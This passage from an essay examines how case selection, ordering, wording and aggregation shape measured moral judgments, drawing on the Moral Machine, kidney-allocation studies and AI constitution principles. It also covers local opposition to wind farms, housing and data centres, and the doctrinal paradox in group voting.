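The review *When piloting health services interventions, what predicts real world behaviours?* similarly reports that hypothetical decisions match real ones less well when a question leaves more to the imagination, though it cites only two studies on that point. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) make a parallel argument about AI in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*. They expect a language model's answers to short scenarios to be a poor guide to what it does as an agent, when it has to pick out the relevant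 facts from emails and files.

Realistic detail doesn't always help, however. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* compared judgments about an imaginary runaway train, an imaginary game show and the same game show staged for real. In the real show, more people thought that a player should press a button than thought that an audience member should. The imaginary show produced the opposite pattern. The train story matched the real show on this point, even though it was more far-fetched than the imaginary show.

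The shock experiments also asked people what they would do, not what they should do. A participant who kept £12 may have thought she ought to have given it up. The detailed version is better for predicting behaviour. To find out what people value, a researcher could tell them which details had changed other people's choices and ask whether those details should matter. Someone who kept more money after feeling the shock might say that it hardly hurt, and she could defend that reason. She would probably be less willing to defend keeping the money because she disliked the other volunteer when they met.

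## Who chooses the cases and words the principles?

Even a researcher who describes each case well has to decide which cases to include. That decision can change the overall result as much as the wording of a question can, and the people she is studying usually have no part in it. People who draw up a list of principles for a public vote have similar influence.

### The mix of cases

Suppose a company wants to know whether people think a language model should refuse to say what dose of a medicine is dangerous. It describes several users who ask this and reports average support for refusing. If w(c) is the weight of case c, meaning its share of the case set, and v(c) is the share of people who favour refusing in that case, then:

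measured support = the sum of w(c) × v(c) over all the cases

Suppose 80 percent of people favour refusing when the user seems to be in distress, and 10 percent when the user is a nurse (these figures are invented).

| Cases with a user in distress | Cases with a nurse | Measured support for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| One half | One half | 45% |
| One tenth | Nine tenths | 17% |
| Nine tenths | One tenth | 73% |

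Depending on which cases it included, the company could report that a large majority opposes refusing or that a large majority favours it, without anyone changing a verdict. The choice of cases therefore frames the result. Asking a general question doesn't avoid the problem, because respondents then picture cases of their own, as Carl did with the three-strikes law.

If the company weighted cases by how often they occur, and nurses asked most of the dosage questions, it would report about 17 percent. But the wrong answer to someone in distress could be fatal, which is a reason to give that case more weight than its frequency suggests. Often it would be better not to average at all, because people want the model to treat the nurse and the person in distress differently, and a model that can usually tell them apart could do so. The average matters mainly when one rule has to cover everyone.

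### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of moral verdicts comes from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that researchers launched in 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. Each group had one to five characters, such as a baby, a doctor or a dog.

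The dilemmas tested nine preferences:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or unfit people
- high or low social status
- pedestrians or passengers
- people crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving

The strongest preferences were for saving humans, more lives and the young. The preferences for saving pedestrians and for staying on course were weak. People were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, which means they spared the young roughly three times out of four. This preference was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Taiwan and Indonesia, and stronger in Latin America.

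The visitors were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as the final word on what societies want. The researchers chose the set of cases. A program generated 13 dilemmas per session, drawing 12 from about 26 million possibilities. Each session included two dilemmas on each of the first six preferences in the list, and the program varied the other three preferences at random. So eight of the 13 dilemmas were about sex, age, fitness or status. Nobody knows how often real cars face such choices, and Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios unrealistically gave the car perfect knowledge of who everyone was and who would die.

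The 49-point figure is a weighted average over these dilemmas. If people care less about sparing the young when the young are crossing illegally, a set of dilemmas with more young jaywalkers would have given a lower figure.

### An option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine had to choose which people the car would save, and could not say that it should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether this restriction changed the answers of 2,352 people in Britain and the United States. One random group had to choose, for example, between a car that kills men to save women and one that kills women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally. In the first group 87.7 percent chose to save women, but in the second 97.9 percent chose equal treatment.

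Bigman and Gray asked general questions about how to program cars, whereas the Moral Machine showed particular accidents. This difference can't explain their result, because both of their groups answered general questions. Bigman and Gray report that the forced answers closely matched the Moral Machine's, though this seems truer of the direction of the preferences than of their strength. Awad and colleagues had found only a weak preference for saving women. A forced choice can make a weak preference look strong, because when the people who could be saved differ only in sex, everyone with even a slight preference for women will choose them.

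Awad and colleagues objected in a reply to Bigman and Gray that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. "Indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the third option just as accurately, and presumably fewer people would choose it. Bigman and Gray had partly addressed this in a second study, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering their personal features. This wording lowered support for equality by at least 16 percentage points on half of the questions, but 92.6 percent still wanted the car to ignore sex and 84.7 percent wanted it to ignore status. The exception was lawfulness, where 53.1 percent preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

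Awad and colleagues also had unpublished answers from people who, after judging 13 dilemmas, could set a slider for each preference, with the middle meaning equal treatment. Among 585,531 users, the most common setting was equality for sex and fitness, but not for age. The only clear conflict with their earlier verdicts was over social status. They had tended to save high-status characters, but with the slider they mostly asked for equal treatment. But each slider started at a position estimated from the user's own verdicts, which probably made the two sets of answers more alike.

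The disagreement about age is too large to be noise. About 80 percent of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally. If 80 percent of Moral Machine users had ignored age in their choices, the gap between young and old could have been at most 20 points, even if everyone else had always saved the young, but it was 49 points. Perhaps the website attracted people who care more about age, or perhaps many people who want the car to ignore age still save the child when they see one in the road, which would be a real conflict between a principle and a verdict. To find out, a researcher could give one random sample both tasks, with a neutrally worded option for equality and sliders that start in the middle.

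### The order of the cases

Two researchers who choose the same cases can still get different answers if they present them in a different order. In 2012 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman published an experiment on professional philosophers, other academics and members of the public. Participants judged pairs of familiar cases, such as saving five people by turning a runaway trolley towards one person, and saving them by pushing someone in front of it. People who considered the push first tended to judge the two acts more alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as it affected the other participants.

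The order of the cases also changed which principles the philosophers accepted. After judging the cases, they said whether using someone's death as a means of saving others is worse than causing a death as a side effect. Their answers depended substantially on which case they had seen first. That would happen if they had based the principle, or at least their confidence in it, on the verdicts they had just given. It also suggests that people can't rely on a principle to correct for an unlucky order of cases.

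In a further study in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants pause and encouraged them to think about other versions of the case. This did not reduce the effect of order, and philosophers who claimed expertise on the issue did no better. Presenting the cases in a random order stops one order from biasing the average, but each person still judges them in some order and might have reached a different view in another.

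### Judging the same case again

People also change their verdicts when the case stays the same. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, 82 people judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to notice.

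In one of these pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, had no dependants and had waited three. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The choices split 53 percent to 47.

For each pair of patients, Boerstler and colleagues calculated the share of a person's answers that went to the patient that person chose more often. This score averaged at least 99 percent for the three easy pairs and between 86 and 88 percent for the three controversial ones. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 percent, so few people were answering at random. But the spread of scores implies that two answers from the same person to the same controversial pair would differ about a fifth of the time. These differences were probably not slips, because people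 could correct a choice before confirming it and did so less than 2 percent of the time. People's answers were less stable when they found the choice difficult.

A pollster may not need to worry much about this, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. If 70 percent of people really favour one patient, but everyone answers against their own view a tenth of the time, the poll will show 66 percent. The problem is greater for a developer who wants a model to predict one person's decisions. Boerstler and colleagues found that models trained on different sessions with the same person made significantly different predictions.

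How often people change their answers also depends on the case set, since they almost never did so for the easy pairs. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a later kidney study with five sessions, deliberately repeated pairs that ranged from easy to hard. A changed answer may be a mistake or a change of mind. If people switch back and forth, they are probably making mistakes. If they switch once and keep the new answer, they may have learned something from thinking about the earlier cases, and their last answer is probably the best one to use.

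### What a choice between two options leaves out

A list of choices also leaves out how people reached them. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 Americans in interviews to explain their decisions about kidney patients. Many researchers model such decisions by giving each feature a fixed weight and adding up the points. Some participants did roughly this, but half of the 20 used thresholds or otherwise didn't count each extra unit of a feature equally. One thought it mattered whether a patient had children, but not whether they had one or two, because losing a parent is terrible either way. Others cared about dependants only if they were young, or gave more weight to waiting time when the patients were otherwise similar.

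Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some said they might judge differently if they knew more about the patients. Four changed their minds about which features mattered. One said that a patient's ability to work should be irrelevant, but then noticed while comparing two patients that it might indicate quality of life. A researcher who asked only the general question would have recorded that work didn't matter to him, while one who collected only his choices might have concluded that he valued productivity.

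Other values can't show up in a single choice at all, because they concern the pattern of decisions. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, prove this for a simple case of sharing. Suppose a school has two equally good prizes to award, and all a teacher cares about is that Lena and Omar get one each. Score a fair outcome 1 and an unfair one 0:

| Who gets the second prize | Score if Lena gets the first | Score if Omar gets the first |
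|---|---|---|
| Lena | 0 | 1 |
| Omar | 1 | 0 |

If a researcher asks only who should get the first prize, the teacher has no reason to name either student. Giving it to Lena is better by 1 if Omar gets the second prize and worse by 1 if Lena does, and these cancel out. However many times the researcher asked, she would get the same answers from someone who didn't care about sharing. Flanigan and Si show that a demand for equal treatment can go undetected in the same way. Someone may think that a patient's religion should never affect the decision, but one choice between two patients can't reveal this. The researcher would have to change only the patients' religions and ask again.

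The proof assumes that the teacher gives equal weight to every possibility for the second prize. If she expects Lena to win it, she will name Omar for the first, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that she prefers Omar. Telling her who won the second prize would solve the problem in this example. If there were thousands of decisions, it would be easier to ask her directly whether prizes should be shared, which is a question about a principle.

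Forced choices also hide the difference between not caring and being torn. A person might find it impossible to choose between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers, and have no preference about whether a trolley hits a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If she has to answer both questions, her answers may be equally arbitrary. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, letting people say they were undecided considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. The simulations don't show how often real people are torn, but the kidney interviews suggest that it happens often enough to justify offering an "undecided" option.

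### Wording and listing principles

Principles depend on the same kinds of decision. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied the wording of principles for AI constitutions. They had a language model, Llama-3-8B, use each of 185 principles to choose between two responses in 1,800 conversations. On average, the model chose the response that people had preferred 57.8 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

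Positively worded principles, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", matched people's choices more often than negative ones, such as "Choose the response that is least unreliable". The odds of a match were 27 percent higher, equivalent to a rise in the match rate from about 55 to 61 percent. The wording may not be the cause, because Kyrychenko and colleagues mostly compared different principles instead of rewording each one both ways. A principle about being helpful may match people's choices better than one about avoiding aggression because people care more about help. The study also can't show that people prefer positive principles, because nobody asked the public what they thought of them.

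The pattern reversed when Kyrychenko and colleagues trained models on a constitution. The trained models improved on several negative principles, such as avoiding aggression, but did worse than the original model on many positive ones, such as being friendly. However, the training conversations came from a dataset about avoiding harm, which could have made the models more cautious regardless of how the principles were worded.

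The best principle also varied with the type of conversation. In conversations meant to test helpfulness, a principle that simply asked for the better answer did best, at 68.5 percent. In conversations about avoiding harm, principles about human rights and personal safety were among the best, at 61.6 percent. A developer who tests principles against people's verdicts therefore has to choose a set of cases first, and a different set may lead to a different constitution.

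Somebody also has to choose which principles to consider. Kyrychenko and colleagues started with 495 statements from AI research, psychology and the public. From the public's statements, they kept the 20 with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement. A language model rewrote the resulting list in a standard form, and the researchers corrected about one in nine of the rewrites. Kyrychenko and colleagues write that in Anthropic's experiment with a public constitution, researchers selected statements based on the public's votes, then grouped and rewrote them. People who voted for the original statements have not necessarily endorsed the final text, even if each step was sensible.

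Repeating a principle gives it extra weight, just as repeating a case does. One of the constitutions in the study had 58 principles, at least four of which were about cultural sensitivity. The researchers drew principles from it at random during training, so cultural sensitivity came up at least four times as often as a subject with one principle, whether or not anyone had decided it was four times as important.

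### Choosing cases more fairly

One remedy is to sample real cases. An AI company could draw at random from its users' requests, with their permission, so that researchers' ideas of an interesting dilemma would not affect the mix. But the sample would represent current users, not the public. It would also miss rare dangers. If one request in 10,000 is of a particular kind, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90 percent chance of including none. The remedy is less useful for self-driving cars, because nobody has a record of the dilemmas to sample from.

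Participants could write the cases themselves. The kidney interviews came close to this: Keswani and colleagues asked each participant which features mattered, then built their first pair of patients so that one of those features favoured one patient and another favoured the other. This gave all participants a choice that was hard by their own standards, but those verdicts couldn't be added up because each participant judged a different pair. One group could instead write cases for another to judge, but the writers might still choose whatever had been in the news, which is how Schauer and Zeckhauser think many bad rules begin.

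The easiest remedy is to publish the selection rule, as Awad and colleagues did. Anyone can then see how many of their dilemmas concerned personal features and object to the number. Publishing the verdicts on each type of case as well helps much more. A reader who knows that 80 percent would refuse the user in distress and 10 percent would refuse the nurse can apply whatever weights she thinks right. She still can't recover verdicts on cases the researchers left out or support for options they didn't offer. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's public consultation, which asked for verdicts on prompts the company had selected.

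The three remedies work better together. A company could sort real requests into types, let the public suggest missing types, and sample enough of each type, including the rare and dangerous ones, to get a reliable verdict. It could publish the results by type, along with any average and the weights used to calculate it. For a vote on principles, it could let people add statements and show them the final wording before asking them to approve it.

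## General support and local opposition to wind farms, housing and data centres

A proposed wind farm is a real case, and the people who judge it may have to live beside it. Residents often oppose such projects even in countries where most people support wind power. Selfishness seems to explain only part of the opposition, although the popular explanation is that these residents are NIMBYs (from "not in my back yard"), who want clean electricity but expect others to put up with the turbines. If selfishness explained all of it, a researcher would have good reason to trust answers about wind power in general over residents' verdicts on a local project.

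### Three explanations

Bell, Gray and Haggett (2005), in *The 'Social Gap' in Wind Farm Siting Decisions*, report that in Britain about 80 percent of the public supported wind energy, but only a quarter of the wind power capacity under contract ever came into operation. They call this the social gap. An individual gap exists when one person supports wind power in general but opposes a particular wind farm. A social gap can exist without any individual gaps, because the people who support wind power in polls may not be the ones who stop projects.

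One explanation is that a minority of opponents dominates planning decisions. Developers usually choose a site, announce it and then defend it, which encourages people to object. An opponent may think a letter could save the view from her village, whereas a supporter knows that one wind farm will make little difference to the climate and doesn't bother to write. If this explanation is right, a random survey near a rejected project should find that most residents wanted it.

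A 1994 consultation on a proposed wind farm at Carno, in central Wales, drew 47 objectors and 40 supporters. A few months later, researchers surveyed a random sample of people a few miles away about an existing wind farm and found 74 percent in favour and 23 percent against. But local opposition tends to fall once a wind farm is running, so the survey may overstate support for a new one. The Carno project got permission despite the objections.

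Another explanation is that general support carries conditions that pollsters don't ask about, as a pro tanto principle does. The Campaign to Protect Rural England welcomes renewable energy in principle but insists that it not damage the beauty and tranquillity of the countryside. If most supporters think like this, they should object to a badly sited wind farm however far away it is and accept a well-sited one nearby. The Dutch researcher Maarten Wolsink reported a survey of an environmental group whose members seemed to judge proposals this way, by how the turbines would look and how they would affect the site.

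The third explanation is self-interest. A town gets very little of the benefit from its own turbines and nearly all of the noise, so its residents want other towns to host them. If so, people should oppose a wind farm near home and accept an identical one that places the same burdens on somebody else. Wolsink concluded that such people exist, but that the "significance remains very limited". Arguments at planning meetings can't show how many there are, because hardly anyone admits to selfishness in public. Bell and colleagues suggest finding out what reasons opponents give in private.

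### The revised account

Bell, Gray and colleagues (2013), in *Re-visiting the 'Social Gap'*, found that the size of the gap depends on what one counts. Between 2004 and 2010, planning authorities approved more than half of the onshore wind farms they decided on. But developers applied to build 854 and built only 201, or 23.5 percent, though they may have built others later. In seven national surveys, roughly 80 percent of people favoured wind energy. Aitken (2010), in *Why We Still Don't Understand the Social Aspects of Wind Power*, complains that researchers who rely on such polls rarely discuss who commissioned them or how the pollsters asked the questions.

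The 2013 article also separates what people think from who has the power to decide. Opponents with different reasons can work together to stop a project, even if they are a local minority. They seem to do better in places with higher election turnout and more second homes, presumably because people there have more money and better connections.

The article adds a type of opponent missing from the first version. Suppose Owen supports wind power but objects to turbines on the hill behind his house. A researcher could ask what he thinks of the same turbines on a similar hill fifty miles away. If he objects to those too, his support is conditional. If he accepts them because he doesn't care who else loses a view, he is a NIMBY. But he may instead accept them because he has walked on his own hill since he was a child and has no such attachment to the other one. Bell and colleagues call such people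 place-protectors and expect them to care less about money than NIMBYs do.

Even a worry about house prices doesn't prove selfishness, because someone may hold the general condition that no wind farm should reduce the value of anyone's house, and be applying it to her own. Bell and colleagues conclude that Britain has many conditional supporters, some place-protectors and probably few NIMBYs. They admit that the evidence is inconclusive, because most studies weren't designed to tell these groups apart.

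### Does distance matter?

If self-interest explains most local opposition, people who live near a project should like it less than people who live further away. Konisky, Ansolabehere and Carley (2020), in *Proximity, NIMBYism, and Public Support for Energy Infrastructure*, tested this with 16,200 people in six American states. In October 2017 they asked about energy projects in development, such as a natural gas pipeline, and interviewed extra people around 14 of them. In their slides in EDF's *Public acceptance and governance energy policy*, they report "almost no evidence of NIMBYism". People near a project saw its costs and benefits much as people further away did. Support depended more on whether people trusted energy companies, how worried they were about climate change, and what they thought of their local environment.

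This is strong evidence against the popular explanation, but companies don't choose sites at random. If they avoid places where residents would fight them, the people near real projects will be unusually tolerant, and a comparison with everyone else will understate the effect of distance. An experiment can avoid this problem by varying the distance at random.

Hankinson (2017), in *When Do Renters Behave Like Homeowners?*, tested how distance affects support for new housing. In this national survey, 3,019 Americans chose between two imaginary buildings proposed for their own town. Each building had seven features drawn at random, including its height, the share of homes for people on low incomes, and its distance from the respondent's home, which ranged from two miles to an eighth of a mile. Since the other features varied independently of distance, a preference for a different kind of building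 can't explain why people chose the more distant one.

Moving a building from two miles away to an eighth of a mile away made homeowners 8 percentage points less likely to choose it if all its homes were at market prices, and 12 points less likely if some were for people on low incomes. The second figure may partly reflect prejudice about the likely residents, as some opposition to racially mixed neighbourhoods does. Renters showed no such aversion on average. In the most expensive fifth of cities, they were 12 points less likely to choose a market-price building when it was close, but they didn't mind nearby buildings with cheaper homes.

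These effects are real but not huge, and a forced choice can't show whether people opposed either building. Two other questions in the survey did ask about support:

| Question, shortened | Owners in favour | Renters in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Should your town make it easier to build, and so get 10 percent more homes over five years? | 28% | 59% |
| Would you support a ban on new housing in your neighbourhood? | 42% | 35% |

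The typical homeowner didn't want more housing in the town, so she wasn't contradicting a principle by opposing it nearby. The share of renters who wanted more homes in the town and the share who wanted none in their neighbourhood add up to only 94 percent, so the totals don't show that any renter held both views.

A San Francisco exit poll provides better evidence of the individual gap. Hankinson's team surveyed 1,660 voters in November 2015. According to Inman's *Renters show homeowner like NIMBYism top tier cities research finds* (2017), both owners and renters wanted more housing in the city, but 62 percent of renters and 40 percent of owners would have banned market-price development in their own neighbourhood. If just over half of renters wanted more housing in the city, at least 12 percent of renters must have wanted both the housing and the ban.

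These renters may have had a good reason to object, since one new block of flats hardly affects rents across a city but might attract richer tenants to the street and encourage landlords to renovate and evict existing tenants. In the national survey, the renters who objected to nearby market-price buildings were mostly those who wanted housing prices to fall. A renter worried about eviction might oppose the same building on any street where it would drive out poor tenants, which would make her a conditional supporter and not a NIMBY. Hankinson didn't ask about other people's streets, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

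### Data centres

Americans are now having a similar argument about data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models. Heatmap Pro, which tracks the industry, counts more than 530 counties and municipalities that have restricted or banned data centres, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

The most useful polls come from Change Research, which asked registered voters about building data centres across the United States, in their local area and on property near their homes. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) gives these results:

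| Where | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the United States | 65% support, 14% oppose | 45% support, 42% oppose | 36% support, 53% oppose |
| Local area | 51% support, 26% oppose | 36% support, 52% oppose | 25–26% support, 65% oppose |
| Near home | 37% support, 40% oppose | 23% support, 64% oppose | 17–18% support, 73–74% oppose |

In every survey, support fell as the site got closer. Data centres looked like a classic NIMBY issue in early 2025, but they no longer do. Between March 2025 and April 2026, support for them fell more than it differed between the national and local questions. By the end of that period, support for building them anywhere in the country was slightly lower than support for building them near home had been at the start. If everyone who opposed them nationally also opposed them near home, then about 72 percent of local opponents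 in April 2026 also opposed them nationally, so their local opposition didn't contradict their general view.

The early support may not have been firm. In March 2025 most voters had heard little or nothing about data centres in their communities, and in January 2026 a quarter of adults still told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they had heard nothing about data centres. Many people may therefore have formed their general opinion from news about particular projects. If so, they may have learned about drawbacks they had not thought of when asked the general question, or they may have judged the whole industry by its most notorious sites, the mistake Schauer attributes to courts.

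Other pollsters worded their questions differently. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports Gallup's results, and Volcovici and Lange report those of Reuters and Ipsos. The Economist and YouGov asked a general question and a local one. The Common Sense's *Americans Divided On New Data Centers* (2026) gives the wording of the general question, and RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* describes the local one.

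| Pollster | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| The Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | Is the construction of new data centres good or bad for the country? | 22% good, 48% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June 2026 | Is it mainly a good thing to build data centres at a rapid pace? | 33% agree, 64% disagree |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2026 | Would you support or oppose a new data centre in your community? | 24% support, 60% oppose |
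| Gallup, March 2026 | Would you favour or oppose the construction of a data centre in your area to support AI? | 27% favour, 71% oppose |

In the polls by The Economist and YouGov, the share who would support a data centre in their community was at least as high as the share who thought data centres were good for the country. The two questions aren't quite parallel, because on the national question people could also answer that data centres were neither good nor bad.

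Comparing one pollster's general question with another's local one would be a mistake, because pollsters' results differ widely even on local opposition. Gallup found 71 percent opposed to local data centres in March 2026, but Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) reports 49 percent in a survey that ended the same month. This 22-point difference is larger than the 12-point difference between national and local opposition in Change Research's April survey. Gallup's mention of AI probably isn't the reason, since Change Research tested questions with and without a mention of AI and found almost no difference in local opposition.

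Some people's support clearly depends on conditions. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* describes a poll in which 48 percent of those who had said they could support a local data centre would oppose it if it added $25 a month to energy bills. Global Strategy Group's *Americans hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026) found people more receptive to data centres that run on clean energy, though America Is All In, the client for the poll, wants decision-makers to build that kind. But as with house prices, a voter who objects to higher bills may be thinking only of her own bill or of everybody's. A pollster could find out which by asking about a data centre in another state that would raise bills there by the same amount.

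### If every town refuses

Local decisions can produce a result that nobody wants, even when each decision is well informed. Suppose ten towns each have a site for one wind farm. Each year, a wind farm would be worth £20 to every resident of all ten towns, but would cost each resident of the town beside it £120 in noise and spoiled views. Whatever the other towns do, accepting a wind farm would leave each of a town's residents £100 a year worse off than refusing it. So all ten refuse, although if all ten had accepted, each resident would have gained £200 a year and lost £120, ending up £80 better off.

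These people would all say yes if a pollster asked whether the region should build wind farms, but they would all say no if asked about the site in their own town. Both sets of answers would accurately reflect their preferences, and it would be misleading to call either set the real one.

Hankinson writes in the published version (2018), "When preferences are scale dependent, the scale of decision-making matters." He imagines two cities whose residents are identical and want more housing everywhere except in their own neighbourhoods. The city that holds a single citywide vote on the total amount of housing gets it, but the city that gives each neighbourhood a veto doesn't.

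The general answer should not always take priority. If living beside a wind farm cost each resident £250 instead of £120, building all ten would leave everyone £50 worse off, and the towns would be right to refuse. Answers to a general question might not reflect this, because people who have never faced a proposal may not know what the turbines would cost them. Residents who face one are more likely to have looked into it, and they know things an outsider might miss, such as which road floods or where the children play. But the fall in opposition after wind farms open suggests that some residents expect the turbines to be worse than they are.

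A government could reasonably use general answers to decide how much to build, and local answers to decide where and on what terms. It would have to include the drawbacks in the general question, for example by asking whether people want ten wind farms if one will be near their town. It shouldn't let local answers block every site unless people also reject the total once they know what it involves, which some might. The Rainey Center finds that American voters increasingly put local concerns about data centres ahead of national security, although the argument about competition with China still matters to them.

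### Payments and rules agreed in advance

Compensation can change a town's decision without changing anybody's values. Suppose the ten towns want only one wind farm. If each resident of the other nine pays £12 a year, each resident of the host town receives £108. Together with the £20 benefit, that more than covers the £120 cost and leaves everyone in the ten towns £8 better off.

The University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) suggests that real payments might have to be large. It surveyed more than 3,200 Americans and asked the 2,642 who didn't support a local data centre what one-off tax rebate for every resident would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent would accept only payments above $1 million. Paying $10,000 to everybody in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That would win over about half of the non-supporters, raising support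 to roughly 59 percent of residents, so a bare majority would cost somewhat less. People may also have named high prices because the offer was hypothetical.

People willing to take the money aren't necessarily selfish. Someone may think it unfair for one town to bear the burden of producing everyone else's electricity unless the town is compensated. Another person may object on principle but be unable to afford to turn down $10,000. Payments can also backfire. Wolsink warns that people may see them as bribes, especially if the developer offers nothing until a dispute has begun. Danish communities often own a share of their wind farms, which seems to reduce opposition, but Bell and colleagues point out that control over the site may matter as much as the profits.

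Timing also matters for siting rules. Suppose the ten towns agree to draw lots for the single wind farm, with no compensation. Before the draw, each resident has a one in ten chance of losing £120, an average loss of £12, and is certain to gain £20. Everyone therefore has a reason to agree, as people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance would. After the draw, residents of the losing town would want to withdraw. Adding the payments would remove their reason to withdraw and leave everyone with the £8 they could expect on average from the draw alone.

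Without some agreement of this kind, governments may find it hard to impose a site. The Netherlands passed a law, known as the Nimby Bill, that let national and provincial authorities force unpopular facilities on municipalities. By 2003 they had tried to use it only once, in 2000, and failed.

Real towns usually know more about their prospects than the towns in the example. A village on a windy hill can guess how a rule about wind speeds will affect it, and will argue for a different rule. Bell and colleagues suggest involving local people before anyone has chosen a site, when they can still influence the conditions. Residents could settle how close turbines may come to houses, how much noise is acceptable and what the host town will receive. Once a developer names a site, they would be well placed to judge whether it meets those conditions.

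## How a group can contradict itself when none of its members does

Residents who have agreed on siting rules still have to decide whether a particular site satisfies them. They could vote on the rules and on whether the site meets them, or just on the site itself. Majority votes under these two methods can lead to opposite decisions, even if every resident is unbiased and consistent.

### Three people and one request

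Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have to decide how a language model should answer a widow who wants help getting into her late husband's email. They are considering a rule that the model should refuse requests to break into another person's account. Ann accepts the rule and thinks it covers this request, so she would refuse. Ben accepts the rule too, but thinks the account now belongs to the widow, so he would help her. Cara thinks it is still another person's account, but she finds the rule too strict and would also help.

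| | Is the rule right? | Does it cover this request? | Should the model refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of them accept the rule and most agree that it covers the request, yet most would help. The example assumes that nobody sees any other reason to refuse. If Cara rejected the rule but wanted to refuse the widow for another reason, the conflict would disappear.

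A pollster who left out the middle question would find 67 percent support for the rule and 33 percent for refusing, and might conclude that people were abandoning their principle in practice. But a person contradicts herself only if she answers yes, yes and no, and none of the three does. Large enough majorities rule out this kind of conflict. If more than 75 percent of people accept the rule and more than 75 percent think it covers the request, more than half must think both, and they will refuse if they are consistent. When the verdict depends on three questions instead of two, the threshold rises to about 83 percent.

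### Judges and workers

The problem first attracted attention in law. In *Unpacking the Court* (1986), the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager complained that theories of how judges decide appeals left out the fact that they decide in groups. Their best-known example, from *The One and the Many* (1993), is a breach of contract case before three judges. The defendant is liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. One judge thinks both conditions are met, another thinks there was a valid contract but he didn't break it, and the third thinks he broke the agreement but it wasn't a valid contract. Two of the three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but two also find that he isn't liable. Kornhauser and Sager called this the doctrinal paradox, because legal doctrine determines which issues the verdict depends on.

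*Precedent-Based Judgment Aggregation in the U.S. Supreme Court* (Friedman and Weymark, 2021) describes the same pattern in *Hein*, a 2007 US Supreme Court case. A 1968 precedent let taxpayers challenge spending on religion that the legislature had authorised, and the Court had to decide whether they could also challenge spending by the executive. Four justices reasoned like Ann, three like Ben and two like Cara. Seven of the nine therefore thought the precedent was good law and six thought it applied, but the Court ruled against the taxpayers by five to four.

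The philosopher Philip Pettit pointed out that any group that tries to base its decisions on reasons can face this problem, which he called the discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives the example of three workers who own a company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if three conditions hold: the danger is serious, the guard would work, and they can all bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, even though two of the three accept each condition.

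A group can also contradict itself gradually. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting other spending, with a majority sincerely supporting each decision.

### Why a different majority doesn't help

List and Pettit proved that no adjustment to the voting rule, such as requiring two-thirds of the votes, can fix the problem in every case. They assumed that each member has a complete and consistent set of views, and asked whether any procedure that meets some modest conditions could always give the group one too. The table lists all their requirements and what a group can do if it gives up each one.

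| Requirement | What it means | What a group can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works whatever combination of consistent views the members hold | Discuss the matter until their views are similar enough for majority voting |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who holds which view | Give one person the final say |
| Systematicity | The group's answer to each question depends only on members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question | Vote on some questions and deduce the rest |
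| Completeness | The group accepts either a statement or its negation | Require a large majority and leave some questions open |
| Consistency and deductive closure | The group never accepts both a statement and its negation, and accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted | Tolerate contradictions, or refuse to draw conclusions |

They showed that no procedure can meet all of these requirements when the questions include two separate statements and whether both are true. The example of Ann, Ben and Cara shows why for a group of three. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of votes matters, and that the same number is enough for every statement. If two votes are enough, the group accepts that the rule is right, that it covers the request, and that the model should not refuse, which is a contradiction. If two votes are not enough, the group can't accept the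 rule, so to be complete it has to accept that the rule is wrong. Only Cara believes that, so one vote must be enough. But then Ann's vote is enough for the group to accept that the model should refuse under the rule, which contradicts its rejection of that rule.

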